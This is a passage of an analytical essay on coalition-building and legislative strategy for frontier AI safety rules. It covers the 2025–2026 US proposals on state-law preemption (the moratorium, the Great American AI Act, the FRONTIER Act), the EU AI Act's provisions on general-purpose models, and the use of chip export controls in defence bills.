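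Junk's results are also compatible with Lorenz's, because Maplight mostly followed newsworthy bills, where Junk would expect coalition diversity to help. Neither study gives safety groups much reason to recruit unlikely allies for an obscure amendment.

### One request or a long list

Lorenz, Dwidar and Junk measured the range of supporters behind a position on a particular bill, rule or issue. In a vote trade, the coalition has many requests, and members support each other's requests to win support for their own. Both kinds of coalition are broad, but evidence that diverse supporters help a single request doesn't show that a long list of requests helps any item on it.

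If a children's charity, an insurers' association and a trade union write to a committee chair to ask only for independent testing, the chair knows that all three want testing. If the same three sign a list of thirty requests, the chair can't tell which requests each would fight for. The insurers may have signed because of a liability rule and might not notice if the testing request were dropped.

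Lorenz's data don't fully separate the effect of diverse support from the effect of trading provisions for support, because a long bill can attract diverse supporters by including something for each of them. He left out the yearly spending bills and the bills that renew existing programmes, but other long bills remained. Some of the benefit he attributes to diverse support may therefore come from trading.

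### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence is about as close as AI politics has come to a very diverse alliance with one request. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable.

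*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and several evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

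More than a year later, Congress has not enacted such a ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that the same institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training also failed to persuade Silicon Valley. This is only weak evidence against diverse alliances, because the request was enormous and the statement wasn't a bill. Most of the well-known signatories were also individuals, whereas Lorenz counted organisations that took positions on specific legislation.

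Another difficulty is that people can agree on a sentence and still want different laws, as the signatories' comments suggest. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all. A strict licensing law might satisfy Russell but not Fry. Drafters of a bill would also have to define superintelligence and decide who judges when scientists have reached agreement, questions the alliance could avoid because its text was so short.

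### The left-right declaration of March 2026

Five months later, a similar alliance put forward a much longer list of demands. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, announced a declaration on 4 March from faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), it contains 34 principles under five themes: human control, concentrated power, human experience, personal liberty and corporate accountability. The principles reportedly include a halt to superintelligence until there is a consensus on safety, much like the demand of October 2025.

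The declaration gives a senator little idea of how many of its signatories would fight for that halt. A union may have signed mainly to protect jobs, and a church mainly out of concern for children who confide in chatbots. If Congress passed laws on both issues and did nothing about superintelligence, many of the signatories might consider that a success.

The declaration isn't a vote trade either, because signing it doesn't oblige a union to lobby for model testing or a safety group to lobby for a rule on layoffs, and nobody loses anything by ignoring the other 33 principles. It may still help organisations meet and find out where they agree. Some of them could then write to Congress asking for one specific thing, such as the independent evaluation in the FRONTIER Act. That letter would be harder to get signed, because a union leader would have to explain to members why the union was using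 its influence to get AI models tested for biological weapons risks. By Phinney's reasoning, the letter would be persuasive partly because it was hard to get signed.

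## Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

Alliances like the one behind the March declaration have had more success in stopping federal AI laws than in passing them. In 2025, trade unions, religious conservatives and left-wing Democrats helped defeat a plan to bar the states from regulating AI. Members of Congress then tried to turn that opposition into a federal safety law but had not succeeded by early December 2026. A bill's supporters have to win at every stage with the same text, whereas its opponents can block it at any one stage and don't need to share a reason for voting no.

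### Veto points

A veto point is a stage at which a law can be stopped, or an actor who can stop it alone. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when more actors have to agree to the change and when their goals differ more.

Suppose a scale runs from 0, where AI developers have no special duties, to 10, where the government must approve every model. A new law needs the consent of three actors, whose ideal positions are 2, 5 and 8. Each accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to its own ideal. If the law is at 4, the actor at 2 refuses anything higher and the actor at 8 refuses anything lower, so the law stays at 4. The same is true of any starting point between 2 and 8. If the law starts at 1, all three would accept a move to 2.

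A fourth actor at 6 makes no difference, because any change that satisfies the actors at 2 and 8 also satisfies the actor at 6. A fourth actor at 10 widens the range in which nothing can change. Counting veto points can therefore mislead. Washington will have the same veto points in 2027 as in 2025, but the people who hold them will be further apart, because Democrats will control Congress while Donald Trump remains president.

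A deadlock can also end without anyone changing their mind. As AI systems get more capable, an unchanged law that once gave protection worth 4 may now give protection worth 1. Some legislators seem to have concluded something like this after the incidents and warnings of summer and autumn 2026.

Real bills involve more than one issue. An actor who mainly wants uniform national rules might accept stricter safety duties in exchange for preemption of state laws, and an actor who mainly wants strict duties might accept preemption to get them. Most federal proposals on frontier AI safety have relied on some version of this trade.

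### Agreeing only on what to refuse

Suppose three equal-sized groups are choosing among a ban on state AI laws, three kinds of protection, and no new law. Their rankings below are invented.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' allies | Age checks | No new law | Model testing | Layoff rules | Ban on state laws |
| Union allies | Layoff rules | No new law | Age checks | Model testing | Ban on state laws |
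| Safety advocates | Model testing | No new law | Layoff rules | Age checks | Ban on state laws |

The ban on state laws loses to the status quo 3 to 0, and each of the protections loses to it 2 to 1. Someone who saw only the vote on the ban might mistakenly think the three groups were ready to pass a law together.

Suppose a scandal then makes all three groups willing to accept any of the protections. They could still fail to settle on one, because two of the three groups prefer age checks to model testing, two prefer model testing to layoff rules, and two prefer layoff rules to age checks. Whichever protection their leaders propose, a majority would prefer another. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle.

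The groups could pass all three protections by trading votes if they trusted one another and gained enough from the trade, but they can defeat the ban without trading.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a large budget bill by one vote. It contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Budget measures can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so putting the moratorium in the bill let its supporters avoid the filibuster. They had also kept it quiet, and Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition didn't pick up much until after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no.

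The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected because it would undo a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed, and lawmakers wouldn't meet again in regular session for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors supported the rest of the budget bill but wanted to keep their states' powers. Steve Bannon didn't think technology companies should go a decade without regulation. Union leaders and left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey also opposed the moratorium.

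Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could lose three votes and still win with the vice president breaking the tie. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republican senators who rebelled. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and added limited exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July.

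Opposition to the moratorium was much weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, because the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it once they knew they had lost. The vote is also weak evidence of what the 99 senators would have supported instead. Paul, for example, is generally sceptical of federal regulation, so his opposition to the moratorium is no reason to expect him to vote for mandatory model testing.

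In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time by adding it to the yearly defence bill, but they gave up in early December after objections from both parties. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

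Trump needed nobody's consent to sign the order, but it had less force than a statute. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a federal rule based on an existing statute. Trump therefore also used the order to request draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other areas, but Congress would have to pass it.

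### Trading preemption for safety rules

Two months before the order, Leicht had predicted that the alliance against the moratorium wouldn't become an alliance for a law. He wrote that it was easy to unite child-safety groups and unions against a measure that "preempts everyone's favorite idea". Getting them behind a specific proposal would be much harder, and harder still as the proposals became more detailed.

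Leicht therefore wanted safety advocates to bargain with their opponents, as Dean Ball had proposed. By his account, one of Ball's main offers was to write SB 53, California's frontier transparency law, into federal law. Leicht didn't think this was enough, because advocates already had SB 53 and saw little risk of losing it. At a minimum, he wanted fairly hands-off testing of models before release, or light rules for the companies that build them. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on some other AI subjects as well as on frontier safety. He expected the negotiations to start in private, since groups that openly bargained with their opponents would lose their allies' trust if the deal fell through.

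A trade like this works best when each side controls what it is offering. Safety groups could stop opposing preemption, but they couldn't make the governors, unions and parents stop. Leicht recognised that legislators who cared about current harms might try to block the deal. He thought negotiators could win over one or two of them by adding something each wanted, and address issues such as child safety in other bills.

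Supporters of preemption could also look for a partner who would ask for less in return, as White House officials reportedly did in June 2026 with their offer on child safety.

### The draft of June 2026

The Great American AI Act was the first detailed attempt at the bargain in the House. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a discussion draft on 4 June with the same four co-sponsors who later joined them on the FRONTIER Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

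The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that each developer would have needed at least one licensed verifier to assess whether its plan was good enough. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which had $15 million. State attorneys general would have helped enforce it.

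In exchange, the states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy, labour and product liability would have stayed in force. But the preemption reached well beyond catastrophic risk. It would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

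The safety duties were a smaller gain than they seemed. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting the governor's signature in Illinois. The core duties would have expired after three years, along with the preemption. Safety advocates in those states would have received a federal version of rules they already had or were about to get, plus the verifiers and a better-funded CAISI.

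Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". His group had already launched ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but didn't think it offered enough to justify preemption.

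The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but still thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections from industry, civil society and labour groups. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, but three of them were sponsors, so the rejection can't have been unanimous.

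The draft's length hurt its prospects. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists sections on layoff notices, employment forecasts, a forecasting prize and the renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. A long-term renewal of that law was already stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Legislators who did not object to model audits could have opposed the draft because of that dispute.

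### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

When Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the June draft into the FRONTIER Act, they narrowed the preemption and changed many of the safety provisions.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
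| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Core safety duties | Expire after three years | No end date |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Every large frontier developer | Only very large ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Lead office | CAISI, authorised at $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary, with no sum specified |

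Some of the changes made the bill stronger. Besides the shorter reporting deadline, *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes a public registry of large frontier developers and a requirement that they disclose their owners to the Commerce Department. The new definition of a large developer also covers some companies that the old one missed. For example, a company with $100 million in yearly revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have fallen below the June draft's $500 million revenue threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

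The verifier rule, by contrast, became narrower. A frontier developer with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would have needed a verifier in June. In July it wouldn't, because its $3 billion over three years falls short of the $5 billion threshold for very large developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", with fewer resources than CAISI would have had. It also notes that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but could not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new law from Congress to cover those models.

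The bill would let officials order a developer to suspend or restrict a model in an emergency. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, violating such an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day. Under the text on LegiScan, these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but a president who signed the bill would give up some freedom to act.

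The bill's supporters came from both sides of the argument that Leicht had hoped to settle. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for relying on licensed verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. King is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which had also published Ball's proposal. Public Knowledge backed the bill after the preemption was narrowed, and Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now called it the "strongest federal frontier bill to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The sponsors had evidently won over some critics without losing all their original supporters.

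Other critics still objected. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that preemption would begin at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines partly support this. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and developers a year to publish their frameworks, but the ban on state requirements has no such delay. California might therefore be unable to enforce its transparency law for up to a year before the federal duty to publish a framework took effect.

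The preemption clause is also unclear. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A court might read "new" to mean that existing state laws survive, although Rep. Lori Trahan's summary describes the clause as aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Carson worried that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers from AI. The incident reporting section partly supports this concern, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and doesn't limit them to catastrophic ones. The bill preserves state consumer protection laws on the use of AI, but only if they impose no duties on developers over how they build, test or release a model.

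### The Senate draft of September

The Senate's negotiators were considering stronger duties than those in the House bill. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, describes a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the initial release decision to the developer and lets officials step in only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

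The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would override only laws on catastrophic risk or many others as well. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have to block a model.

Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They controlled more of the Senate's veto points than the House sponsors could. Thune could schedule a vote, Cruz could hold a committee session, and Klobuchar could help find Democratic votes to end a filibuster. But they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

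On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass his bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. Unanimous consent saves days of floor time, but any senator can block the bill by objecting, and Kennedy wasn't sure whether anyone would. He thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

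### Can the opponents of preemption agree on a law?

A letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September is some of the best evidence against Leicht's prediction. The signatories include Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, as well as groups that work mainly on AI risk. They asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They mentioned rules on children's chatbots only briefly, among other measures they said deserved attention. So organisations whose members mostly care about other harms endorsed a specific set of frontier safety rules.

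Signing the letter, like signing the March declaration, committed nobody to work for those rules. The signatories also described their requests as the minimum they would expect from a federal framework, which gives them a reason to oppose anything weaker. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate draft let states exceed the federal rules, so both fell short of the letter's terms. A shared list of minimum conditions can help an alliance negotiate, but it also makes it easier to block a bill.

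A group can set conditions for a law and still support a bill that doesn't meet them. Public Knowledge signed the letter and also supported the FRONTIER Act, presumably because it thought the bill was better than the status quo, though not as good as a federal floor. Congress is much more likely to pass a law if enough groups support a bill they consider an improvement than if each insists on its first choice.

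Sen. Marsha Blackburn has been similarly flexible on preemption. She helped kill the moratorium in 2025, when Congress was offering little in return for preempting state laws, but was willing to include preemption in a bill that also imposed federal duties. According to a summary from her office, the bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would also require developers to draft and follow protocols for that risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

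### Did the safety rules get stronger?

In November, the House proposals dropped the ceiling on state laws. Trahan was revising her bill so that states could keep stronger rules. On 19 November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also preserve stronger state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no operative clauses, so it is too early to say whether the bill's safety duties would be stricter in practice than those in the FRONTIER Act.

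Between June and November, the preemption that safety advocates would have to accept in exchange for a federal law clearly shrank. The House proposals went from three years of fairly broad preemption to permanent but narrower preemption, and then to no preemption of stronger state laws. The safety duties didn't improve as steadily. The FRONTIER Act was stronger than the June draft on reporting and duration but weaker on verifiers, whistleblowers and funding. The Senate's duty of care strengthened the duties most, but it appeared alongside preemption of uncertain breadth. So there is little sign that narrowing preemption made the safety rules stronger.

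The House bill had another weakness. A verifier could find a company's precautions inadequate, but the company had no legal duty to make them adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no current law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. The Senate's duty of care might fill this gap, depending on its wording.

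Leicht expected the terms available to safety advocates to get worse, but on paper they have improved. Advocates who refused the June draft can now support House proposals that would leave stronger state laws alone. The better terms help them only if the proposals have a reasonable chance of becoming law, and so far Congress hasn't passed anything, as Leicht had also feared.

### Where the votes would have to come from

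Each concession to the opponents of preemption gives its supporters less reason to vote for the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor wouldn't prevent one, because states could still set stricter rules. If Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours and a state requires them within 24, a developer has to meet both deadlines. Obernolte might support Trahan's revised bill anyway, but it would no longer achieve one of his main aims.

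Some in the industry also wanted a federal law. TechNet, a network of technology executives, called for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and described the June draft as "a constructive starting point". Companies that supported the draft partly because it would preempt state laws would have less reason to support a federal law that left them subject to state laws as well.

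Even with every Democratic vote, a floor bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Hawley is a plausible candidate because he opposed the moratorium and is interested in AI companies' conduct. It is hard to name anyone else with confidence, and nobody has published a count of senators' votes on any of these proposals. Democrats could weaken the filibuster, but Trump could still veto the bill.

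Trump asked for preemption in his December 2025 order, and a floor bill would give him little of it. The obvious concession, which Trahan had just given up, is to preempt state law only on the catastrophic-risk duties that the federal law would impose. Negotiators could delay preemption until the federal verifiers were ready, which would answer Carson's complaint about the gap. They could also set an end date for preemption and keep the federal duties permanent. Some groups would still refuse any limit on the states. The negotiators would need to know whether those groups could persuade enough Democrats to vote no, and whether Trump would accept such limited preemption.

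## Putting a technical rule inside a larger law

Supporters of a testing rule who can't find four Republican senators to back it could attach it to a bill that those senators already want. A package bill joins measures on different subjects so that they pass or fail together. The yearly defence bill is one example. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose final text came out on 8 December, has nine divisions, which cover the State Department, water projects and forests as well as submarines and fighter aircraft.

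### How a package can carry a rule

Putting a narrow rule in a larger bill can help it become law if the larger bill has to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades. A senator who wanted to stop one clause would have to vote against the whole bill, and a president would have to veto all of it. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto just over a week later. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compares such bills to "the last train to leave the station" and describes the pressure on party leaders to add one more item.

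A clause can also pass because few members read it, as Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted about the moratorium on state AI laws. The defence bill of December 2026 is more than 4,000 pages long. Reading it at two minutes a page would take over 130 hours, and the House could have voted on it the week it came out.

Finally, a bill's sponsors can add a clause to win a member's vote. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). If two supporters had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed, so any two of them could have asked for something in return for their support. This helps a testing rule only if a member with a decisive vote cares about testing, and most members would probably ask for something their own voters would notice.

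Political scientists call very large packages omnibus bills. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) counted a major bill as an omnibus if it covered at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower topics, and was much longer than the average major bill. The defence bill would qualify easily. Many observers thought that leaders used omnibus bills for political reasons. According to the University of Colorado's summary of the book, Krutz found that these bills also made Congress more efficient, by letting it get around committee disputes over jurisdiction and threats of a presidential veto. A frontier safety bill faces both problems, since several committees handle AI and Trump may not want to sign a separate bill.

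Packages also reduce the number of votes on individual clauses. An analysis published by LSE (2014) found that when the Senate debated spending bills as one package, it held 29 per cent as many recorded votes on amendments as when it debated them separately. Having fewer votes protects a clause from senators who would like to remove it in public, as they removed the moratorium in 2025. It also gives supporters fewer chances to add a clause on the floor, so they have to persuade the people who write the package. The finding is about spending bills, and the effect on a defence bill could differ.

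### What can go wrong

Each of these advantages has a matching risk. If a bill has to pass, its managers will drop anything that might stop it. They often do this in the last private negotiations between the House and Senate, after most members have lost the chance to object. House Republicans lost the new work requirements in their 2018 farm bill this way.

If few legislators read a clause, few will notice that it is vague. Negotiators short of time may prefer vague wording because it lets both sides believe they have won. An agency or a court then has to decide what the clause means, and companies that lost the argument in the legislature can make it again to the agency or court.

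A rule inside a larger law is also at risk of being changed whenever the legislature revises that law. If the law binds thousands of companies, complaints about another chapter can open the testing chapter to revision too. A separate testing law might stay unchanged for years because nobody finds time to amend it.

The larger bill can also fail for reasons unrelated to the clause. Lee reported that Democrats blocked the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 because they objected to Trump's war in Iran. House Republicans had arranged to attach a contested voting bill to their version. Supporters of a technical clause in the defence bill could only wait for those disputes to end.

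### How the EU AI Act came to cover frontier models

The European Union's AI Act is probably the most important case of a frontier safety rule inside a larger law. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it was mainly a product-safety law, similar to EU rules on toys and lifts. A provider's duties depended on what its AI system was used for. The provider of a system for screening job applicants would have to manage its risks, document how it worked and check it against legal requirements before selling it, while the provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties.

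General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, because the same model can screen job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. If a small company built a hiring tool on another company's model, it would be responsible for the tool but might know little about the model. Companies that built on others' models therefore had a reason to want the law to impose duties on model developers, even if they didn't care about catastrophic risk.

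The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. About 18 months before the final negotiations, France proposed extending the Act to these models, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). In June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament adopted a position that put duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, which it called foundation models.

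By November 2023, France had changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in a paper that opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed voluntary self-regulation instead. Kraus connects the reversal with Mistral, a French AI company that had raised 105 million euros that June. Cédric O, whom Kraus describes as one of Mistral's co-founders, had been France's digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Much larger technology companies were also lobbying.

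The EU's voting rules help explain why the three governments didn't get their way. On most laws, a group of governments can block a decision in the Council only if it has at least four members that together represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy represent about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more government, which they could plausibly have found. But the vote would have been on the entire Act. A government that blocked it to get rid of the chapter on models would also have lost the rules on hiring systems and medical devices, and would have had to explain this shortly before the European elections of June 2024.

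Parliament could block the Act as well, and its negotiators insisted on binding rules for the most capable models. The same talks had to settle when the police could use facial recognition, and governments wanted looser limits than Parliament did. So both sides had something to concede, although no public document shows that they traded one issue for the other. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the governments' ambassadors approved it unanimously in February 2024.

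Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. Parliament had wanted to require far more developers to reduce risks. Dropping that requirement was a small loss for someone whose goal is to regulate frontier models, because the deal still covered the models that mattered most.

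### What the threshold does

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model presumably has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate this number in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Increasing the model to 120 billion parameters with the same data raises the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above it.

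A developer can therefore usually tell before training starts whether the extra duties will apply. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer, and officials don't have to show first that the model is dangerous.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold today may be more dangerous than one that was above it in 2023. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and lets it change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times as high, and American officials could raise it but not lower it.

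The duties are much less precise than the threshold. A developer has to evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or which results would be unacceptable. Legislators who had trouble agreeing on whether to include the chapter were unlikely to agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and any method they chose in 2023 would be out of date by now.

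EU lawmakers left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. Its chapter on safety and security lists four kinds of risk for developers to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm.

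The code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must still comply, and has to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Vague drafting did less damage here than it might have, because the Act set a deadline for the code, named an office to oversee it, and let the Commission write common rules itself if the process failed. Companies that dragged out the process might have ended up with rules they liked less. The arrangement still has a weakness, because officials and experts can revise the code without a new vote in Parliament. This helps the code keep up with the technology, but it also makes it easier to remove a demanding test when few people are watching.

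### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed revising the AI Act as part of the digital omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. European companies had complained about the cost of the rules on high-risk uses. Many of the technical standards for complying with those rules weren't ready, and several governments hadn't yet chosen authorities to enforce them.

The European Parliament approved the revision in June 2026. Its announcement, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council gave its final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

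| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties on models | August 2026 | No change |

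The delay therefore applied to the product-safety rules, the original core of the Act, while the chapter that three large governments had tried to remove kept its dates. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the date for the enforcement powers did not change.

Legislators changed the Act's timetable more than its substance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the revision mostly delayed those demands. The revision also simplified some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It added restrictions on AI that produces child sexual abuse images or non-consensual intimate deepfakes. So reopening a law can make it stricter, at least on a subject that most voters easily understand.

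There are at least three plausible reasons why the frontier duties were not postponed. First, they had already applied for several months when the Commission made its proposal, and suspending duties in force looks worse than postponing future ones. Second, the Commission already had an AI Office and a finished code of practice, whereas the standards for the high-risk rules were not ready. Third, the frontier duties bind few companies, several of which had already promised to follow the code, while the high-risk rules affect a very large number of European businesses, each of which can complain to its own government.

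The last reason is encouraging for narrow goals because it suggests that a rule with few targets also has few opponents when a law comes up for revision. But those opponents can be powerful. Kraus reports that the Trump administration had lobbied against implementing the AI Act, but this evidently didn't delay the frontier duties. It is harder to say how much the duties achieve, because the Commission has only been able to fine model developers since August 2026, and a duty that remains in law can still be weak if officials hesitate to enforce it.

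### Chip controls in the defence bill

A clause that fails in the American defence bill one year can return the next. In 2025, Congress considered adding the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, leading a wider effort, and negotiators removed it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). An attempt to use the same bill to preempt state AI laws also failed.

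Chip export controls meet the three tests of a narrow technical goal fairly well. They bind a few manufacturers, officials need expert knowledge to decide which chips count as advanced, and few voters follow the issue. They are also one of the few tools governments have for influencing who can train a frontier model, although their supporters in Congress talk mostly about competition with China.

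In July 2026, legislators planned to add three bipartisan chip bills to the Senate's version of the new defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House's version did not include them. Nvidia and AMD again asked the administration to get the clauses removed or softened, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The companies had reason to hope for a repeat of 2025, since the administration had recently let Nvidia sell some of its chips to China.

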